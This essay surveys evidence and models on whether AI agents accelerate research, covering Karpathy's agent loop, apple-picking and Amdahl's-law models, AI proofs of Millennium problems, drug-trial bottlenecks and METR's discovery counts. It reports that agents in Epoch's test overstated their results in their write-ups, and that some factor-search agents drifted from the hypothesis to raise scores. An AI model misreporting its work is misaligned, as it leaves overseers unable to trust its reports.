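Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran the best-known experiment with a single agent in March 2026. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how he asked a coding agent to speed up the training of a small language model and left it running for two days. The agent edited a 630-line program, trained the model for about five minutes, kept the change if it helped, and repeated this about 700 times. About 20 changes survived, or roughly one in 35. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%, an average of just over half a percent each.

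Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods for tuning machine learning systems automatically. He replied that those methods were far weaker than his agent, which could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. But several of the agent's changes were the kind AutoML also finds, such as better values for constants in the training procedure. One was a new random seed, which is hard to call a discovery. In a later round, Karpathy told the agent to borrow ideas from a related project, and it also made some useful changes to the architecture.

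The agent found 20 changes that Karpathy hadn't found by hand, but we can't tell from one run whether 7,000 experiments would have found 200 improvements or 25. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to use swarms of such agents, which would test ideas on small models and then try the best ones on larger models.

Epoch AI set agents a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). They had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores reflect both ability and memory.

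Epoch tested only one target method, and its result doesn't show what ten times the budget would have done. Still, the result is consistent with Karpathy's. His run used experiments that needed little compute and produced a series of small improvements, each of which somebody could have found by tinkering, while the compute-heavy experiments in Epoch's test mostly failed to produce one deep idea.

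### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turned this pattern into a simple model. (This is Tom Cunningham, who also classified the landscapes; both work at METR.) Possible improvements are apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but picks slowly. An agent picks fast for the money but can only reach the lower part of the tree. The share of apples still on the tree is

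λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

where λ is the share that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of money. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people do, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1. If we spend the whole budget on one or the other, the share of apples picked is as follows:

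| Units of money spent | Agents only | People only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% |

In this example, agents pick many more apples than people at first, but by the fifth unit they have picked almost all they can reach. The first unit spent on agents yields as many apples as 2.9 units spent on people. The second adds only as many as another 1.3 units spent on people, because most of the apples within the agents' reach are already gone. However many agents we add, they can never replace more than 5.1 units of human work. A stronger model that could reach 60% of the tree would quickly pick 50% more apples.

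That is why two agents are worth less than two people. A second person finds only slightly fewer apples than the first and can always climb higher. From a loose reading of the evidence up to March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimate an agent's reach on well-studied problems at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. Running the agent twice would not double that reach in either case.

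The best policy in the model is to spend on agents first and then switch to people. With these numbers, the switch comes after 1.8 units of spending, when the agents have picked a third of the apples. People would have needed about four units to pick as many. After the switch, people pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per unit as they would have without the agents.

Most earlier models predict something more dramatic, a lasting increase in the pace of research. In some, AI multiplies the productivity of human researchers, so if everyone works twice as effectively, research effort doubles for as long as they have the tools. In others, AI systems are already as good as human researchers, and cheaper computing adds more of them. The earlier estimate that a thousand times the research effort would eventually raise knowledge 7.6-fold belongs with these models, because it treated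 machine effort as equivalent to human effort, which agents that can reach only part of the tree couldn't supply.

The record of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, fits the apple-picking model fairly well. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. Cunningham and Shetty count four recent steps that AI systems helped with. Two of these saved about 1% each by replacing slow code with faster library calls or merging two operations. Muon, a training method that people devised during the contest, saved 21% and has since spread to much larger models.

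The model has a hard cut-off, however, while real difficulty probably has none. An agent may have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular deep idea, rather than no chance, so a million attempts might find it, as with the harder problems on the imaginary list of 100. On a graph that stops after a few hundred attempts, such slow progress would look much like a ceiling. The plateau that Tan and colleagues studied had another cause, since fresh copies of the same AI model could find ideas that the stalled copies had missed.

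Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model also simplifies by assuming that pickers don't learn where the apples are and that nobody has to wait for scarce experimental compute. In reality, a human discovery often puts new apples within an agent's reach, as Muon may have done by giving agents a new method to tune. New models also arrive every few months, so a series of jumps may look like smooth progress. Cunningham and Shetty also allow for agents that improve themselves. If the apples one generation picks make the next generation taller, and there are enough apples just out of reach, agents could keep reaching higher without human help.

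### A better model or a longer search?

Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Research*, gave nine models 50 tasks from research reports on the Chinese stock market. In each task, the agent had to turn an economic idea into a *factor*, a formula that ranks shares, and then improve it over ten rounds of testing on past prices. They scored every version on a later period, from July 2024 to July 2026, and didn't show the agents those scores. They ran each model five times and averaged the results.

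All nine models improved between the third round and the tenth, by 13 to 26 points. The choice of model made a bigger difference. After three rounds, Claude Opus 5 scored 75 and DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from 2025, scored 14. Among the eight models with an independent capability rating, the higher-rated ones always started higher on a standard measure of return relative to risk. But the rating was much worse at predicting how much a model would gain from further rounds.

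Extra search can still be the cheaper option. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 83 after ten rounds, higher than Claude Opus 5 after three, at about a sixteenth of the cost. The apparent conflict with TasteVal, where the newer model was better value, arises because TasteVal compared a model already working at full effort with its successor, while this comparison is between a very cheap model and an expensive one early in its search.

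How an agent divides its rounds also matters. Deng and colleagues compared one search of ten rounds with five separate searches of two rounds each, from which the agent submitted the result that did best on the development data.

| Model | One search, 3 rounds | One search, 10 rounds | Five searches, 2 rounds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65 | 83 | 90 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 50 | 68 | 73 |
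| MiniMax-M3 | 37 | 56 | 62 |

Several fresh starts beat one long search each time, much as Tan and colleagues found. The early rounds seem to matter most. When GLM-5.3 did the first three rounds and the weaker Qwen3.7-Plus did the other seven, the result scored 76. When Qwen3.7-Plus did the first three instead, the result scored 72, even though the stronger model did the other seven.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these scores. A language model graded part of each one by judging whether the factor still expressed the original idea, though its grades agreed reasonably well with those of human experts. That grade fell between the sixth and tenth rounds for seven of the nine models, so the later gains came partly from drifting away from the hypothesis. Some models' training data may have covered the market's behaviour after July 2024, which would make the later period a less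 independent test. Ten rounds is also a short search compared with Karpathy's 700 experiments.

### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

OpenAI has carried out by far the largest known search of this kind. On 8 September 2026 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem is to determine whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can ever break down. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the answer in 88 hours. They proved that the fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it, and a computer has checked the proof.

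That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. So a very large parallel search can solve a famous problem, at least when a proof checker can reject every wrong answer. The result is also hard to reconcile with a low limit on what agents can do. In a passage from before the result, quoted by Cunningham and Shetty, Terence Tao compared AI tools to machines that jump two metres into the air and get over the lowest walls. He expected the next big advance in the models to get them over a few more, but the Navier–Stokes problem was not one of the easier problems that the low walls represent.

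But one success can't tell us how much the number of agents contributed. Suppose, for illustration, that the agents worked independently and each had the same chance of finding the proof in 88 hours. The chance that at least one succeeds would then be:

| Chance for one agent | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
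| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | practically 100% |

OpenAI's success is compatible with all three rows. In the first, it was lucky to succeed even with 10,000 agents, and in the last, it could probably have succeeded with a few hundred. The numbers could also be different if the agents shared partial results. To find out which row applies, someone would have to run the same model on the same problem with 100 agents and with 1,000, several times each. We would also need to know how many other problems OpenAI tried at this scale without success. This one run also can't separate the effect of more agents from that of a better model.

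The dispute over credit makes the result even harder to interpret. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. The proof is correct regardless, but outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute.

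The run is much stronger evidence for the association argument if the agents found their promising method themselves, because a hint can replace an enormous amount of search. AlphaEvolve, for example, improved at once when mathematicians told it only that a better answer existed. If the agents began with a method that people had found, the run mainly shows how fast they can complete a difficult proof once somebody has chosen the direction.

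On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge followed with a proof that the flow can break down with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). This result is stronger, because zero force is a special case of a smooth force. They relied heavily on AI, but they are experts and chose what to ask it. Their proof doesn't provide the missing comparison either, since they used different tools and worked for longer than 88 hours. The comparison is also getting harder, because any model trained from now on may have the proof in its training data.

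## What limits discovery when ideas are plentiful?

OpenAI's 10,000 agents could work at full speed because a computer can check a proof quickly. Most fields have no verifier that fast. Suppose a project takes a year, and a share s of that year goes on a step that a machine makes k times faster. The step now takes s/k of a year and everything else still takes 1 − s, so the project runs

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

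times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However large k gets, the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − s). If generating ideas takes 20% of a project's time, making it instantaneous speeds the project up only 1.25 times. If 80% of the work becomes instantaneous, the gain is fivefold.

| Share of the work a machine speeds up | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 1,000 times faster | Instantaneous |
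|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

A machine's speed makes little difference until the machine does nearly all the work, assuming the rest of the work stays the same. But good ideas can reduce the rest. Take a laboratory that spends 20% of its time on ideas and 80% on testing them. Instant ideas alone make it 1.25 times as fast. If the ideas are also so well chosen that it needs only a quarter of the tests, it becomes five times as fast. Much of the disagreement about AI and science is over how much testing better ideas can save.

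### Tasks that cannot replace one another

Economists generalise the formula with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. A café that runs out of oat milk can use soy milk, but no amount of milk will make up for a lack of coffee. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest tasks limit the total however abundant the others become. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 chapter and warned that bottlenecks could restrain growth. They also found that growth could still explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

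Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies it to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that take up a share s of spending. Written in terms of σ, his result is that progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and the limit is the one from Amdahl's law with money in place of time. As σ rises, the laboratory can rely more on the tasks that machines do well.

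| σ | Machines perfect at 20% of spending | At a third | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.25 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 625 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones mostly uses a σ of 0.5. About a third of research spending goes to things other than staff, so perfecting every existing research machine would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of that non-staff work, because the rest needs telescopes, buildings and chemicals, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

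The gains are much larger if AI takes over work that people do now. If machines were infinitely capable, automating a quarter of human research tasks would raise progress per dollar fourfold, automating half would raise it ninefold, and automating 90% would raise it 225-fold. The share of tasks automated therefore matters more than how capable the machines are. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to make machines about 100 times as productive if it took over 60% of human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it took over 80%.

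The value of 0.5 comes from a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who found that inputs were complements in every one of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they covered, with a median σ of about 0.5. But they studied variation in the people doing the research, and a machine might substitute for a laboratory more or less easily than one researcher does for another. Jones also argues that computers have already made some research tasks almost infinitely faster. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

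A different choice of σ can greatly change the conclusion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a model in which σ is 1 and thinking has a weight of 0.7 in research. In that model, increasing thinking alone by a factor of 1,000 multiplies research effort by 126. With the same weight and a σ of 0.5, it multiplies research effort by only 3.3.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Tonetti extend the weak-link idea to the whole economy. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But they attribute most productivity growth to giving machines more tasks. If businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened, even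 with today's better machines.

They then simulate two futures, both with a σ of 0.3. If AI continues the pattern of private business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than with a constant growth rate, and annual growth reaches just 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower future, whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97% of them makes almost no difference for 75 years.

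Jones and Tonetti based their estimates on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead in private business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The projections have also changed between versions. The March 2026 version gives the 13% figure, while Agrawal and colleagues cite a version in which output is 19% above trend after 40 years.

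In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because he or she expects automation to arrive sooner than Jones does. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. But someone can accept the weak-link equation and still expect very fast growth if they think AI will soon do nearly every task.

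### Amodei's case

Dario Amodei grants that such limits exist in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggests discussing "the marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how quickly. He imagines millions of copies of a brilliant model running at 10 to 100 times human speed, and lists what would hold them back: the pace at which cells and animals grow, possible gaps in the data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

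Amodei expects these obstacles to slow the machines a great deal at first and less later, because the machines can look for ways around all of them except physical law. A biologist might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or build an instrument that collects the missing data. Besides generating ideas, the AI he describes would do or direct nearly everything else biologists do, including running experiments through robots or by giving people instructions.

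His forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years rests on his view that much progress comes from a small number of powerful tools and methods, perhaps one major advance a year, and that small groups often produce them from knowledge that has been available for years. Scientists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If a shortage of talent delays such discoveries, far more talent could make them at least ten times as frequent. He does not predict a hundredfold gain, because experiments take time and often depend on earlier results.

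Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain requires eliminating 90% of the time. In Benjamin Jones's model with a σ of 0.5, a tenfold gain is impossible if more than about half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer. Amodei can reply that these models start with a fixed list of tasks, whereas a tool like CRISPR replaces slow tasks with quicker ones. This argument makes his forecast more plausible than it would be under Amdahl's law alone. The history of drug research weakens the argument, though, because the number of new drugs per dollar fell for decades despite powerful tools such as sequencing, combinatorial chemistry and robotic testing.

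### Patients, laboratories and robots

Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis as saying that designing a drug takes ten years on average, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. If four of those ten years went to finding and preparing a molecule and six to trials in people, making the first part instantaneous would still leave six years, so the whole process would be only 1.67 times as fast.

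Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because companies test drugs that barely work, and statistics support him. To compare a drug with a placebo under the usual standards, a trial needs roughly

16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25. Covid-19 vaccines, which worked very well, took less than a year to develop and test.

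But even a drug with a strong effect can still need a large or long trial. A company must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. And if a drug is meant to prevent dementia ten years from now, researchers must either wait ten years or find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Finding such a sign would be a major discovery in itself, and Scannell and Bosley think drug research lacks valid early signs.

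Rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has taken longer to test than it took to design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. More than four years later, in June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the first trial to give some indication of whether the drug works. The trial lasted 12 weeks and had 71 patients. On average, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The results were encouraging, but the groups were small, and the drug still needed a larger and longer trial.

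Slow trials don't rule out Amodei's forecast, because companies can run many at once. Ten times as many good drugs in trials would eventually mean ten times as many approvals a year, even if each trial took as long as before. But the companies would need far more patients, doctors and money, and research that depends on a trial's result couldn't start until the trial ended. If each trial took six years, companies could complete one round and part of a second in a decade.

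Laboratories can expand faster than trials. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds of experiments, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, using the results of each round to improve the next, and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. But those reactions take hours and need only tiny volumes of liquid, whereas robots can't speed up a study that has to wait for mice to age.

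Better prediction can also create more laboratory work. A 2024 study by Cavalli, described by Agrawal and colleagues, found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions of protein shapes. If a laboratory tests more predictions because they are easy to produce, its output may rise a good deal, though testing still limits how much it can produce.

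Predictions can fail for reasons that more computing doesn't fix. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that searches for porous materials able to pull carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the materials it picked had trouble binding the gas. One critic wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had wanted to try out better techniques, not to identify new materials conclusively.

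### When the experiment is a training run

Experiments can limit AI research too, even though they run on computers. A researcher who wants to know whether a new method improves large models may have to train a large model, and chips are scarce. If researchers and experimental compute are good substitutes, a laboratory with millions of AI researchers could make do with fewer experiments by designing them better, but if they are complements, the extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

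Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and research staff can replace each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of the two changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their main estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 2.58, which means the two are easy to substitute. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

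The estimates disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, but the largest models come to require a hundred times more of it. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. Over the period, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If the relevant input is compute, they were shifting towards something that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. If the relevant input is full-size experiments, they kept buying them even as their price rose relative to staff, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

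The data can't show which description is better. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that every company could run the same number of full-size experiments every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A later estimate, also for OpenAI in 2024, is that 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That makes the ratio 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3, though the two sources may separate research from training differently.

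Full-size experiments may also be less essential than the second estimate implies. If a model a thousandth of the size gives a reliable answer, the same chips can run a thousand experiments instead of one. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed, but AI researchers could increase it by learning more from small tests. TasteVal gives some support for this, because Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with less than half the experimental compute. But those experiments ran on a single chip, and the model might not save as much on the largest training runs.

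A year later, Whitfill and Wu joined seven other economists and AI researchers in writing a broader study, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They call the 2025 findings inconclusive and offer no new estimate of σ. They ask whether AI contributes enough to AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. For that, they calculate, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9% since coding agents appeared, but stress that both numbers are very uncertain and that the gain has recently been rising. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) omits experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

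Cunningham and colleagues also show how Amdahl's law can produce a burst of progress that stops. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times more efficient, the total compute needed falls by just under half. Progress is fast while AI is improving that process, then stalls until someone improves the other one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

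### After the discovery

A finding often needs further work before it is useful. AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, but a flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), in "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes", reports on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of these 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed. The final share could be much higher, because some of the reports may have been recent and the ledger may lag behind the repairs.

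This is the backlog of Weitzman's model in practice, and finding flaws faster only lengthens it. Sending a tested repair with each report, or putting the most dangerous flaws first, would help more. A backlog of flaws may also be worse than a backlog of untested molecules, because other people can find the same flaws and exploit them. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI because nearly all of them need strengthening before growth takes off, while an attacker has to break only one.

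Scientific journals face a similar queue. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kusumegi and others, which found that researchers who adopted language models posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the preprint server. Those papers need referees, who are mostly volunteers with their own research to do. Language models also make weak papers read better, so editors can't reject them as easily at a glance.

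### A model for both views

Agrawal and colleagues begin their chapter with two economists' views of AI and growth that seem far apart. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add at most 0.9% to output over ten years, leaving out its effects on science because he didn't expect large ones in that time. Charles Jones, in a 2024 thought experiment about the risks of AI, considered growth of perhaps 10% a year if machines could produce ideas themselves. Agrawal and colleagues want a model that can accommodate both views, and they would call even a rise in growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

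The model multiplies the productivity of four research stages, from generating questions to testing. The optimistic view follows if AI makes several stages more productive at once, and the cautious view if AI improves only one or two of them slightly or if something such as a clinical trial keeps testing slow.

However, multiplying the stages together favours the optimists. If AI triples productivity in the first three stages and leaves testing unchanged, the model gives 27 times as many ideas. If we instead treat the four stages as equally important weak links, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, output only doubles.

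Besides bottlenecks, the chapter's main reason for caution is that Agrawal and colleagues assume human judgment will remain hard for AI to match for about ten years. They describe this judgment as a sense of which questions matter, which guesses are promising and which results to believe. Their own evidence shows that such an assumption can quickly become outdated. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a solver can infer a new rule from a few examples, leading models scored no more than about 9% in early 2024. By January 2026, the best system scored 54% on a harder version, where people average 60%. Agrawal and colleagues expected the gap to narrow further but not to close across the full range of human judgment.

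According to their chapter, a person must still supply the high-level intuition in mathematics. Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis contradicts this, because Claude made the mathematical choices itself. The chapter's point that clinical testing may be a bottleneck for all the earlier stages of medical research has held up much better.

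## Has the rate of discovery risen so far?

If slow trials and experiments hold science back, discovery should have sped up first in fields where a computer can check a result quickly. It has sped up in some of these fields, but not all. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published by METR in August 2026, plots about twenty public series of discoveries and checks whether the trend in each changed around January 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, had risen sharply, and results in mathematics had risen somewhat. Records in optimisation, such as the shortest time to train a small model, had continued to improve at their previous rate.

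The total number of discoveries is better evidence of whether the rate has risen than individual announcements are. A company can truthfully announce that its AI solved a problem that somebody else would have solved a month later. AI lifts the total above its earlier trend only if it adds discoveries or brings many of them forward.

### Flaws, open problems and speed records

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Annual pace compared with 2025 | Share marked as AI finds |
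|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The last column probably understates AI's role, because people who report a flaw don't have to say how they found it. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to "Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws" (Krebs on Security, October 2026).

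Many of the new flaws are minor. Of the 15 AI-marked flaws in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, 12 had the lowest severity rating. But the number of more serious flaws in cURL also rose, from two in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026, and only three of those 14 were AI-marked. Across METR's sources, the more severe categories generally grew less than the others.

Attackers were slower to use the new flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew 45% on the previous six months and the number exploited grew 10%, according to VulnCheck figures quoted in METR's note. Attackers often start using a flaw months after its disclosure, so exploitation may catch up. "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that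 the exploited share was still near 1.4%. If that share has held steady, attackers are now exploiting about twice as many flaws as before.

METR went through five published lists of open problems in mathematics and found three problems that AI had helped to settle, at least partly, in 2026. Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro resolved Problem 44 on Ben Green's list, and OpenAI's Astra settled half of Green's Problem 100 by constructing a kind of infinite group whose existence had been in doubt.

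METR calls this weak evidence, and a rough calculation supports that. Mathematicians resolved 13 of Green's problems from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In the eight months after Green revised his list in December 2025, three more were resolved, counting the half as a whole and including one that METR doesn't attribute to AI. At the old pace, three or more would be resolved in eight months by chance about one time in eight.

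Paul Erdős's problems form a much longer list, and solutions to them increased in 2024 and again in 2026. But METR has no good explanation for the 2024 rise. It also had to reconstruct the dates from a website run by Thomas Bloom, who warns that the site doesn't record how quickly people solve the problems.

The optimisation series look different:

| Series | Recent progress | AI's known part |
|---|---|---|
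| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | One patch that made it 0.6% faster |
| Gurobi, a program for planning problems | Faster by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its last four yearly releases | None credited |
| Hutter Prize, for compressing Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 | None claimed |
| CIFAR-10, training an image classifier | Record of 2.59 seconds cut by about 23% | The latest recognised record |
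| nanoGPT speedrun | Regular progress since September 2025 | Five contributions, mostly small |

Seven months is too short to judge some of these series. Gurobi is released once a year, so its series doesn't include 2026. The best bound on the matrix-multiplication exponent has improved six times since 2010. Even if that pace had tripled in January, there would be almost an even chance of seeing no improvement by August. The Stockfish result is more convincing, because a third party plays 20,000 games between each development version and the same opponent, so a large acceleration should show up within months.

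### Why flaws and not chess programs?

METR suggests four possible reasons for the difference:

1. People may simply have spent more on finding flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them with its Mythos Preview model.
2. Some fields may suit language models better than others.
3. Companies may keep their best optimisations secret.
4. Some series may be too poorly recorded to show a change.

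METR can't yet say how much each of these matters. It also warns that AI agents collected and analysed the data, and that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

The difference between the series may also depend on what they count. Flaws and solved problems count whenever they meet a fixed threshold, while the optimisation series count only records, which are harder to multiply. That can't be the whole explanation, because a sudden large increase in testing should still bring a burst of records at first, and some records in mathematics have since jumped.

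METR also chose contests with long, dense histories, where able people had been competing for years. AI may be setting records mainly on problems that had attracted less effort. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and that it slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results with some months' work. That is a lot of records for one project, but none of them would appear in METR's optimisation series.

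Secrecy could also affect public contests. Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with developing frontier language models, at first without telling users when the limits applied. These limits may have made the model less useful to people competing in the nanoGPT speedrun.

### Mathematics after August

METR's count of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with one solved and six open, was out of date within weeks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September made it only the second time anyone had solved one, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. That is two in about ten weeks, after one in the previous 26 years. A status report by Yam News (November 2026) lists what remains: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the "mass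 gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem. (The Riemann hypothesis is also on Hilbert's and Smale's lists, so anyone who adds the lists together will count one proof three times.)

Most forecasters didn't expect this. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the projected date for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July and was 2035 just before the announcement. Others expected too much. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted at least a million proved conjectures and solved problems by the end of the year, but OpenAI's largest known release, in October, contained 377 results.

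The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeta function's zeros of interest lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic reports that when a non-mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, Claude failed to prove it but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Norman Levinson had reached a third in 1974 and Brian Conrey two-fifths in 1989, and people had added less than two percentage points in the next 37 years.

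Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released the full proof on 20 November. In the statement that Mowshowitz reprints, he describes how he and Claude found it:

1. Mathematicians had long ago proved a simpler version of the hypothesis, for objects called function fields. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on how many times over a function is zero at a point, known as its multiplicity.
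2. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, so the argument doesn't carry over.
3. Alpöge noticed two quite different ideas at work together in a simplified problem, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real one.
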